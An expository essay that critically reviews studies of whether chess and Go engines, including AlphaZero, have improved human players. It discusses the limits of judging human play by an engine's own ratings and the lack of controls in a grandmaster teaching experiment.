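People now study with engines, and their play has improved as engines measure it. *Exact, Exacting*, a Lichess analysis of world championship games, found that the average loss per move had fallen further and varied less since about 2007, and credited chess engines. But before a match, players memorise openings that engines approve, so part of the improvement may come from repeating the engines' own moves.

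In Go, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the change on a much larger scale in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to compare the estimated winning chances after the professional's choice and after the program's own. Professionals' moves improved significantly after programs overtook them. Players also left known sequences more often, and their new moves became associated with better decisions.

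The increase in novelty suggests that professionals were doing more than repeating moves from older human games. It does not show that they had become better at judging unfamiliar positions, since a move that is new to human play can still come from study with a program. The program that rated their moves was also the same kind they had been learning from. If programs of that kind misjudge the same positions, a player who learns their errors will appear to improve.

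In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something more general than particular moves. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished its preferred lines from inferior ones, and called these patterns concepts. They kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what human games contained. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

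All four grandmasters scored higher on the last set of puzzles than on the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain is about one extra correct answer. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from familiarity with this type of puzzle.

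The correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero preferred. The grandmasters therefore became better at predicting AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as becoming better at chess. To test whether they also improved at chess, researchers could have them play out similar positions against equally strong opponents before and after the lessons, and compare their scores.
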